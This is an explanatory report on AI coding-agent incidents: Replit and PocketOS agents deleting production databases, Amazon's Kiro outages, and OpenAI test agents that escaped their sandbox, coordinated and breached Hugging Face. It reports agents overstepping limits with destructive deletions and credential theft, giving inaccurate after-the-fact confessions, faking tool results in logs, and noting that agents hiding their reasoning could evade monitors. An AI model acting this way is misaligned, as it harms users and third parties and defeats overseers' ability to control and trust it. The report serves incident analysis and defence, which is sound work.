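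Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes that people deleted through its dashboard. Deletions through the API, the interface that programs such as agents use, took effect at once. If the API had applied the same delay to the volume and its backups, PocketOS's service would still have gone down, but Crane noticed within about ten minutes and would have had almost two days to cancel the deletion. The agent's token must not be able to override the delay, since an agent that can delete a volume might otherwise also be able to erase it permanently before the delay ends.

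Delayed deletion is less suited to Replit's case. A push changes tables inside a database that still exists, so there may be no deletion request to delay. Point-in-time restore can undo such a push because the service records every change and can rebuild the database as it was at a chosen moment, such as the minute before the push.

### Confirmation outside the prompt

Lemkin and Crane had both given their agents written rules. Such rules make a forbidden action less likely, but nothing in a prompt can block a request the agent has already sent. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.

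A confirmation step is hard to design for an API because, as a Hacker News commenter observed, there is no box in which to type "DELETE". A service could require the volume's name in the request, but an agent can supply it as easily as a person can. Another commenter described Amazon's "deletion protection", a setting on some of its cloud services that blocks deletion until a separate request turns it off. This guards against careless scripts, but an agent with a broad token could send both requests. The confirmation has to depend on something the agent lacks, such as a code sent to a phone or a credential held elsewhere.

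Such a check would have held the request at PocketOS before Railway carried it out. It would also have held the push at Replit if the service had recognised it as destructive. A destructive push is harder to recognise than a request named "volumeDelete", because many pushes are harmless. The person confirming also needs to know what the action would affect. They can learn little from a volume number, but might stop if told that the volume serves the live booking system. Some organisations require a second person's approval, a control at issue in Amazon's incidents of 2025 and 2026.

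Checks inside the coding tool are weaker. Cursor's documentation, as quoted by Crane, describes guardrails that can stop commands that would alter or destroy production environments. The PocketOS agent put the deletion in the text of a web request, which it sent with an ordinary program for that purpose. A filter that checks only for dangerous program names would miss this, though nobody has established whether that is how the command got past Cursor's guardrails.

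### Why the agents' confessions are not evidence

Both agents wrote what looked like a confession when their users asked for an explanation. Crane presented his agent's text as "the agent on the record, in writing". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and that it rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked for a score.

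A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of its context. When Crane asked his question, the context probably contained the agent's rules, the deletion and his demand for an explanation. An apology that lists each broken rule is a likely continuation, regardless of why the agent ran the command. By then, the computation that produced the command had ended. The model can draw on what the harness saved, such as tool calls and any reasoning the model wrote out beforehand, and can fill the gaps with something plausible.

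The Replit agent's account conflicts with the known facts in several places. The agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days. It also wrote that it had destroyed all versions of the database, but the rollback then restored one. It wrote that it panicked when queries returned nothing, which doesn't explain why they came back empty before the deletion.

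The PocketOS text is more coherent but also has problems. According to the text, the agent violated every principle it was given, but the rule quoted there forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the deletion did not use git. The text describes the deletion as irreversible, but Railway reversed it. It also describes the agent as having guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This may be true, but readers can't check because Crane's post reproduces nothing the model wrote before it sent the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution about the incident's details for a similar reason.

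Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about how much a model's explanation of its own actions reveals. Some noted that people also invent reasons for what they did, and one cited experiments by Anthropic as evidence that models have some access to their own internal states. Others replied that even the reasoning a model writes before acting doesn't reliably reflect how it reached its output. The most useful suggestion was to treat the explanation as a clue to which part of the prompt may have triggered the behaviour.

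The agent's confession alone isn't evidence about the cause, but an investigator can test a clue in it. The tool log shows whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it acted. Engineers can also rerun the agent from its saved context with the real services disconnected. If it attempts the deletion in 12 of 100 runs, and in none after they correct the credential mismatch, they have evidence about the cause.

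The same caution applies to anything an agent reports about recovery. Lemkin told Nolan that he would now challenge a claim like the Replit agent's. Staff should check the host's documentation and try the restore function themselves. They should also cut off the agent's access before questioning it because, as Abdelwahab observes, an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse.

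### Model, tool, host or customer

Crane blamed Cursor for guardrails that did not work and Railway for its tokens, immediate deletion and backups. He set aside whether the model was responsible, but stressed that he had used what he called the industry's best model, with explicit safety rules, so that nobody could tell him to buy a better one. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, and an old part of the API that lacked the usual delay before deletion.

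The Daily WTF faulted PocketOS for keeping the token in its files, and several Hacker News commenters blamed the company for relying on a single provider. One of them pointed out that the model had issued the command and that changing the tool around it would not make the data safe. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) argued that such deletions are failures of tools, not agents. Madden wrote it for his employer, Prisma, which makes database tools, so the argument also suits the company.

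The Replit deletion caused less dispute. Masad called it unacceptable and said it should never have been possible, while SaaStr accepted some fault for misunderstanding how the database was set up. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that the unreliability was common to all models and agent vendors. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, thought software developers should never rely on AI guardrails alone.

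These explanations are compatible. At PocketOS the model chose a deletion nobody had asked for, Cursor ran it, Railway executed it without delay, and PocketOS had left the token on disk and kept no recent copy elsewhere. A different choice at any of these points would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller. Railway was in the best position to prevent another such loss, because it had already built the delay and only had to extend it to the API. There it would protect every customer from mistaken deletions by any agent, script or engineer. Customers can't count on their host to do this, though, and an independent backup is the one protection they can arrange alone.

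### What the companies changed

Within days, Replit began separating development from production databases, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the feature as in beta. Masad also promised better rollback, agent access to internal documentation, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but noted that a planning mode would not enforce a code freeze.

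Replit has since further separated its production and development databases. Production databases run on Neon, an outside provider, while development databases have run on Replit's own infrastructure since December 2025. In *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, Thom describes how a deterministic tool carries structural changes from development to production.

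Replit's development and production databases now also have different recovery methods. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that save the code, the agent's conversation and connected databases. Research systems for agents have adopted this approach. For production databases, Replit's *Data recovery* describes point-in-time restore, with seven days of history on the Core plan. To restore a scheduled backup, the user has to type "restore". Replit keeps the data that the backup replaces, but the user has to ask its support staff for help to recover it.

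Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups. It promised to make the scope of each token clearer, but had not finished that work at the end of April. On Railway's forum, sungkhum started a thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, in which customers pressed Railway on the issue. One of them had already added a separate backup system to his project, and another still wanted tokens with narrower scopes. By then Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. Crane told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day.

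Railway now encourages customers to use its built-in agent, which Abdelwahab says submits every destructive operation for the user's review. But one customer, johanstivenrengifo, wrote in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that he had asked this agent to analyse a connection error, and that it deleted his database and the disk holding its data, then set up an empty replacement. The report rests on his word alone and is undated, so it may describe the agent before Railway's changes.

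## Amazon, 2025 and 2026: approval of agent changes and a dispute over cause

Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, normally needs two people to approve a change before it takes effect. The Financial Times reported that Kiro caused a 13-hour disruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, in December 2025 after engineers let it act without that approval. Amazon blamed the engineers' access settings. In March 2026 its online shop had several outages, and the company again disputed how much AI had contributed.

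### The December disruption

The Financial Times published its account in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers let Kiro change a system in mid-December, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

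In its published reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows AWS customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, which GeekWire reported was in mainland China. Amazon added that no customer had enquired about the interruption and that it now required peer review for production access. In that reply, Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length or describe what Kiro did.

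Most of this is compatible with the newspaper's report, since a minor tool in one region can be down for 13 hours. The direct contradiction is over the Financial Times's claim that AI tools had contributed to a second AWS disruption. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in the company.

The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) classifies the case as an AI incident. Its summary is labelled "AI generated" and repeats the claim that there were at least two AWS outages, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

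### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the longest, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see their account details or product prices for about six hours.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, devoted a regular weekly meeting to the problem. A briefing document for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents dating back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. It is unclear from the two versions alone whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassment.

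The most detailed figures come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV relayed. On 2 March the shop displayed wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to the problem. The 5 March outage led to 6.3 million lost orders, and the documents attribute it to a production change that bypassed the formal documentation and approval process.

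Amazon published another correction that month, stating that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was probably the 2 March incident. If so, by Amazon's account, the far larger outage three days later did not involve AI. That outage would then be evidence about skipping approval, regardless of who or what wrote the change.

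Reports also differ on what Amazon now requires. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. But the documents that NDTV describes set out a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two people to review each change to about 335 critical retail systems. The denial and the documents could both be accurate if the reset covered every change to those systems, with or without AI.

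Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers in November 2026 to put results for customers ahead of how much AI the engineers use.

### Why user error and agent error can both be true

The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. If the Financial Times is also right about the deletion, the disruption had at least two causes: someone had granted too much access, and the agent used it to delete a working environment. The disruption would probably not have happened if either had been absent.

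Amazon argues that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool, or through manual action. The role did permit that, but an engineer may have been less likely than Kiro to delete the environment. Organisations often give experienced staff more access than they routinely need, and rely on them to hesitate, and perhaps ask a colleague, before doing something drastic. An agent with the same access can go from diagnosis to deletion before anyone has read its plan. The two-person rule should have forced a pause, but the operator's permissions let Kiro skip it.

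*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a smaller case with the same structure. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were real and destroyed the live site and its database. AWS helped him recover the data. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent both prepare and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

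Amazon's March statement has the same problem. In it, Amazon called the cause of the one AI-related incident "unrelated to AI", but also said that the engineer had followed bad advice from an AI tool. The two claims are consistent only if "cause" means the missing safeguard that let the mistake spread. Last Week in AWS, an independent commentary site, mocked the distinction between an AI that writes bad code and one that reads outdated documents.

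### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The access records would show what Kiro's role allowed and what it should have allowed. If the intended role would have blocked the deletion, the configuration error was a necessary cause. The agent's instructions and saved plan would show whether the engineers had asked for a deletion or knowingly accepted one. If they had, "user error" would fairly describe the whole event.

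If they had not, investigators could rerun Kiro in a copy of the environment, as they could with the PocketOS agent, and give engineers the same task and permissions for comparison. If Kiro deleted the environment in 10 of 50 runs and none of 50 engineers did, the agent's choice would be a substantial part of the explanation. Amazon's argument that any tool could have produced the same result would be much stronger if the engineers deleted it about as often as Kiro.

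The logs also have to distinguish the agent from the person. When an agent uses an engineer's identity, anything it deletes may be logged under the engineer's name. AWS has since addressed this for agents that a team shares. Each group of these agents has its own identity and permissions, and the changes it proposes appear under its own name, according to ENTER.CO's *AWS rediseña su plataforma para un usuario que no es humano* (2026).

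AWS wrote an internal report on the December disruption but never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The report probably answers some of these questions.

### Approval by a second person

Approval works only if the agent cannot apply its own change. The agent submits the exact change to a separate system, which holds it for review. A reviewer who did not request the change sees where it would take effect and what it would create, alter or delete. If the reviewer approves, the separate system applies that version with its own credentials. Any later edit cancels the approval. Otherwise, an agent could get a harmless version approved and then run a different one.

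The reviewer of the change that the Financial Times describes would have seen that the plan began by deleting a live environment. The obvious question would have been whether Kiro could build the new environment first, move customers across and then delete the old one. Narrower permissions could also have stopped the deletion, even if the reviewer had missed the problem.

### Releasing a change in stages

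A reviewer can miss a defect that appears only under real use. Staged release limits the harm by exposing a few users first:

1. The release system sends a small share of traffic, such as 1%, to the new version and leaves the rest on the old one.
2. It measures failures on the new version separately and compares them with a limit that engineers set beforehand.
3. If failures pass the limit, it halts the release automatically.
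4. It then reverts, sending all traffic back to the old version, which has kept running. If failures stay below the limit, it increases the share and measures again.

Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and normally fails on 0.1% of them, and a bad change raises the failure rate to 2%. If the new version receives 1% of traffic, it handles 10,000 requests an hour and fails on 200 of them. If it receives all the traffic, it fails on 20,000 an hour.

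The engineers set the system to halt if ten or more of the first 1,000 requests fail. At 1% of traffic, those requests take six minutes to arrive, and about 20 of them fail. The limit would stop this change more than 99% of the time and would almost never stop a sound version, where about one request in 1,000 would fail. If reverting the change takes another five minutes, about 17 more requests fail.

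| How the team releases the change | Failed requests on the new version |
|---|---|
| To 1%, with an automatic halt and a five-minute reversion | About 37 |
| To 100% at once, with the same halt and reversion | About 1,690 |
| To 1% for an hour with no limit, then to 100% for an hour, then the same reversion | About 21,900 |

Releasing to everyone at once reveals the defect sooner, because 1,000 requests arrive in under four seconds. But it does far more harm, because the bad version handles a hundred times as many requests while it is being rolled back.

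The system has to measure the new version separately because a fault in it would barely change the service's overall figures. If 1% of traffic goes to a bad version, the overall failure rate rises only from 0.1% to about 0.12%. A person or a program also has to act on the measurement. Knight Capital installed its new code on a few servers at a time, but nobody checked the result.

Test environments are a poor substitute for live systems. Help Net Security's *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (2026) describes a LocalStack survey in which 97% of respondents reported production failures that staging environments cannot reliably catch. LocalStack sells isolated environments for testing cloud software, so it has an interest in the finding. Still, some of the causes it lists, such as differences in network connections and resource limits, are good reasons to expect live systems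 to behave differently from test environments.

Staged release suits some changes better than others. If Amazon's 5 March change could have run on 1% of traffic for the same six hours, and the losses had shrunk in proportion, the company would have lost about 63,000 orders instead of 6.3 million. Staging would not help if an agent deleted a database that every customer shares, because the deletion would affect all of them at once. A limit on failed requests may also miss a page that loads normally but shows the wrong delivery date, so a shop should monitor completed orders too. Rare defects take longer to detect in a small release. At 1% of this example's traffic, a defect that affects one request in 100,000 would appear about once in ten hours.

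### What approval costs

Reviewers who see many harmless changes in a row may start approving by habit, as in Yan's experiment with simulated agent actions. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

A second reviewer helps less than it seems. Two reviewers who each independently catch half of all bad changes will together miss a quarter of them, but if each assumes that the other has read the change carefully, they could easily miss more than half.

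Approval also takes time. Suppose a team makes 40 changes a day and two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on every change. Review then takes about 27 person-hours a day, more than three people's full working time. If agents raise the number of changes by a quarter, that rises to about 33 person-hours. The delay matters most during an outage, when waiting for a reviewer prolongs the harm. Organisations therefore often keep an emergency route that skips approval, and they need to make sure an agent cannot inherit access to it.

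Sending every AI-assisted change to senior engineers would add work for people who already do much of the correcting. Nolan reported that in a 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud company, nearly 30% of senior developers said correcting AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers.

Automatic checks can replace part of human review, but only if the agent has to pass them. According to @IT's *AIが書くコード「エラー率はJavaがPythonの6.7倍」*, AWS studied about 1.5 million exchanges from its own staff's use of Kiro between January and June 2026. Kiro includes a tool that checks code for problems such as undefined names, but the agent used it at least once in only about 3% to 22% of coding conversations, depending on the model. AWS also cites an experiment suggesting that blocking the agent from finishing until it has fixed the errors could reduce acceptance of incorrect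 code from about 90% to about 8%. These checks miss most faults in logic, so a reviewer still has to judge whether the change does the right thing.

### Surveys of AI-written changes

In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Inc. Russia reports from the same survey that 82% of respondents have staff check most or all AI-generated code by hand. But 58% said reviewers understand only the general intent of the code, and 11% said reviewers mainly check whether it runs and passes its tests.

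Other surveys link AI-written code more directly to failures, and their backers also sell remedies. Coleman Parkes conducted one for Undo, which sells debugging tools, and found that agents had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). A vice-president at CloudBees, which sells software-delivery tools, promotes another in TechRadar's *The visibility gap that's smuggling risk into AI code* (2026). Of the more than 200 technology leaders surveyed, 81% reported more production problems tied to AI-generated code. Although 93% had a formal process for reviewing and releasing such code, only 56% always enforced it.

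These are respondents' impressions, and more problems don't necessarily mean that each change is riskier. Half of LeadDev's respondents reported at least 25% more proposed changes per developer since adopting AI tools. If the risk per change stayed the same, a 25% increase in changes would produce about 25% more failures. A better study would measure outages per thousand changes, with separate figures for human-written and AI-written code, and for reviewed and unreviewed code.

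TestMu AI, which sells software testing, surveyed software teams for *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026). Among teams without separate automated tests, 49% reported more defects reaching users, compared with 38% of teams that ran them. Teams that test may also be more careful in other ways, so the tests may not explain the whole difference. Only 13% of the teams had a plan for responding to AI errors.

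## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: detecting and containing agents across two companies

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI took another week to discover that they were its own. The damage was at a different company from the one running the agents, unlike in the incidents at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon, where the people using the agent suffered the damage themselves and so soon knew that something was wrong.

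The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents got past the controls on their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems, using software flaws and credentials left exposed online. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its usual blocks on hacking to measure what the models could do without them.

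*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

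### From the first warning to the public statement

The dates below come from the two companies' reports, except for the cut-off on 13 July, which Wijk and colleagues confirmed from the agents' transcripts. Times are in UTC.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags a scan of the research network; on-call staff let the test continue | |
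| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of a shared service, and shut it down | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11 July | | Agents first read data from a production system, at 04:38 |
| 13 July | | Staff cut off the agents, whose last recovered action is at 14:14 |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion |
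| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03; staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | Staff find evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, and tell Hugging Face | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found |
| 21 July | The company makes a public statement | |

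Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* lists OpenAI's enquiry under 16 July, but OpenAI's written report gives 17 July.

### How long each company took

Measured from the agents' first access to production data, the two companies compare as follows.

| Time taken to | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | At most about 58 hours | 8 days 7 hours |
| Contain | About 58 hours | 8 days 13 hours, to begin stopping the tests |
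| Attribute | 9 days | 9 days |
| Disclose publicly | 5 days | 10 days |

The containment figure for Hugging Face assumes that the last recovered action came just before the cut-off. The company has not published the time of detection. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says only that staff detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents had entered on a Saturday. The company also announced that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

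Those two days mattered because the agents moved quickly. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine eleven and a half hours after the first access to production data, then gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44% of the recovered actions fell on Saturday 11 July. Reading and acting on an alert that morning could have kept the agents out of most of what they later reached.

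OpenAI's eight days are harder to interpret because the alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI took about 55 days from the observation in late May to recognise what its agents were doing. It connected the agents to Hugging Face about a day after the alert and told the public a day after that.

OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained full control of a server. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt every test of a given type at once, a kind of kill switch that Knight Capital also lacked.

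### Why the victim saw it first

Hugging Face collects security data from across its platform and uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. Detection was easier because harvesting credentials is abnormal on a production platform, whoever does it. The early steps probably looked ordinary, though, because the agents used real users' valid credentials and Hugging Face's customers routinely create and upload datasets.

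OpenAI had the opposite problem. An agent taking a hacking test is expected to scan networks and write attack code, so signs of an attack could look like signs that the test was working. That may explain why the responders advised on 27 June that the test could continue. They had already traced the scan to ExploitGym and seen that agents were using a shared service, which supplied them with software packages, as a message board and a route into the network. OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. The operators at the DuPont plant made a similar mistake when they attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem.

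The package service failed late on 4 July, and the next day a new investigation found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had administrator control. OpenAI closed the flaw and reported it to JFrog, the software's developer. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication, although on-call staff had seen it in June. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Each of the observations from May, June and July could be mistaken for a technical fault, but together they indicated that agents were cooperating to escape their limits.

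OpenAI missed another chance on 17 July to connect the breach to its own agents. Hugging Face's disclosure had described thousands of actions by an autonomous system, apparently built on software for security research and running in many short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI had recently restarted a security test with tens of thousands of agents. The resemblance is easier to see in hindsight, and Hugging Face itself thought the attacker might be using a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. But OpenAI asked only whether the breach had exposed its own data. Searching its outbound traffic for Hugging Face's addresses would probably have shown that day whether its agents were involved.

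The three days mattered because the agents still had access to OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator control. If OpenAI had recognised its part in that attack on 17 July and stopped the tests, it might have prevented this.

### What identity and action logs would have changed

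Many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for the package service. A record of its use could show that an agent had made a request, but the credential did not identify which one. Staff also could not revoke it for one agent without cutting off every other user.

A separate, short-lived credential for each test run would have solved both problems. The service would then have recorded each request's run, model version, destination, time and result. If Hugging Face had reported a suspicious connection at 16:07 on 11 July, OpenAI could have searched for requests at that minute, found the run and looked up everything else it had done. Runs that wrote messages for one another would also have stood out, since each should have been working alone.

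The agents used other people's credentials and worked through third parties' machines, so better identification of agents at OpenAI would not have made them recognisable to Hugging Face. The link had to come from comparing both companies' records. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and an outside account that the agents used for storage. Neither company has said when Hugging Face first noticed that address. If Hugging Face had the address by 17 July, including a list of suspicious addresses in its reply to OpenAI's enquiry might have established the link at once.

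Logs also have to be complete and out of the agents' reach. The transcripts OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues recorded when each run started and ended, but not when each action took place, so the investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times. Many transcripts had small gaps, partly because an agent's container, the isolated environment it ran in, sometimes reset. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, although the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

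This finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no observed attempt to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both could be true if OpenAI means that agents never changed a log after it was written. Wijk and colleagues also found no agent that had successfully done this. But a log that accurately stores a faked result still misleads anyone who reads it. The remedy is to compare the transcript with a second record made somewhere the agent does not control, such as the network gateway.

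Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* suggests that the main lesson is that organisations can see little of what their agents do. That fits much of what happened in July, but not 27 June, when staff saw the behaviour and let it continue. More data would not have helped them without a rule about when to stop.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed and repaired the damage

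*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, published on 27 July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Many of the records came from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from it while stopping the intrusion, and the company matched these with records from its own servers and programming interface. Without that machine, the company would have known much less about what the agents attempted.

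Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported, so their number is a poor measure of harm. Hugging Face ran language-model agents over the log to find the actions that mattered. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days, and advises other organisations to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

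Using AI agents makes the analysis faster but less reliable. Wijk and colleagues also used them, and one agent missed a large amount of data, which nobody noticed for some time. Hugging Face could check its reconstruction against its own server records, so the main sequence of events is fairly reliable, but it may still have some individual actions wrong.

Replacing credentials was a large part of the repair. The company revoked the credentials it knew the agents had taken, began replacing others as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. The precaution was sensible because the agents had reached stores of credentials for cloud services, source code and the company's internal messaging. They could have copied everything in those stores, so waiting for evidence that each credential had been misused would have been too slow.

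Revoking a stolen credential is also not enough if the intruder can make a new one. OpenAI's package service signed the credentials it issued with a key, which agents stole on 13 July. Six days later, other agents used the key to issue themselves a new administrator credential. In such a case, the service has to stop accepting the old key, which invalidates every credential signed with it.

Hugging Face then had to check whether its customers could still trust what they downloaded. On 16 July it reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and that it had verified its published software packages and container images. It did not describe its method. A common one is to compute a digital fingerprint of each published file and compare it with one recorded before the intrusion. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but the comparison is useful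 only if the intruder could not alter the recorded fingerprints.

Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package does not show that the agents lacked the access to publish one. OpenAI's later report supports this distinction. Agents had changed a private store of Hugging Face's source code and proposed a code change that triggered automatic tests, but the proposal was closed before it could reach a release.

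The July notice also left open whether the intrusion had affected customer data. By 27 July, the company could report that the agents had accessed customer content in five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and had read some technical records of search queries. Because the company published what it knew after three days and corrected it later, users could replace their tokens 11 days earlier than if it had waited for the full reconstruction.

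### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the outage of 4 July and lasted about two days. Staff rebuilt the package service, removed the shared credential from new research jobs and blocked the known flaws. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, which may have looked like proof that the repair had worked. Cybersecurity tests resumed the next day. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached the internet by another route.

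The repair had closed particular routes but had not changed the agents' tendency to look for new ones. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with an apparently impossible task kept searching for another way to pass. They had the same tasks after the restart, so they still had a reason to search.

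OpenAI could have restarted in stages, as careful software teams do when they release a change. A trial of 300 agents would have tested the repair far more safely than restarting tens of thousands. If 1% of agents would try to get round the network controls without prompting from others, a trial of that size would have about a 95% chance of including at least one attempt. It would miss behaviour that emerges only in a larger group, and somebody would have to examine the results before expanding it.

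The second stoppage, which began on 19 July, was much broader. Staff ended the active ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones. They cut off all outbound network access from the research environment and later removed the package service from it. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the models' weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. Yet on 29 July staff found another version in the same family and shut that down too, which shows that an organisation needs to know where every copy of a model is running before it can confirm that the model has been stopped.

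OpenAI requires each job to have a restricted environment, limits on network access, suitable prompts, monitoring and review before it can restart. Even lower-risk cybersecurity tests were not cleared automatically. These conditions are stricter than those of early July, but they list safeguards without specifying what the safeguards must achieve. It would be more useful to require staff, before restarting a job, to replay the July behaviour in a sealed copy of the environment and show that the alert reaches someone and that the stop works within a fixed time.

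### The new plan for monitoring and response

Much of the plan concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software examines a model's actions and the reasoning it writes while it works. OpenAI had used this mainly for its internal coding agents, but has extended it to the training and testing of its leading models and aims to cover every job in which a model can use tools.

The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a page is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, when the test continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. If staff had stopped the tests within an hour of the alert on 19 July, the tests would have ended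 100 minutes before agents actually read the stored secrets.

The pause still depends on people. OpenAI is working on software that will end a test automatically if nobody responds, and on rules that name who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. It has not published its false alarm rate. If most alerts are harmless, tired staff may start to clear them too easily, much as reviewers come to approve an agent's requests by habit.

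OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since these agents discussed their plans openly. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tried to disguise their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. However, the claim concerns a known incident, and agents that learn to reveal less in their reasoning would be harder to catch.

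OpenAI already offered customers another control, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but the research environment did not use it. Blocking all hacking would have defeated the purpose of ExploitGym, but reviewing attempts to reach real outside systems would not have interfered with the intended test.

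### OpenAI's report and the independent one

OpenAI and the METR and Redwood researchers published separate reports on 26 August. They overlap less than their subject suggests.

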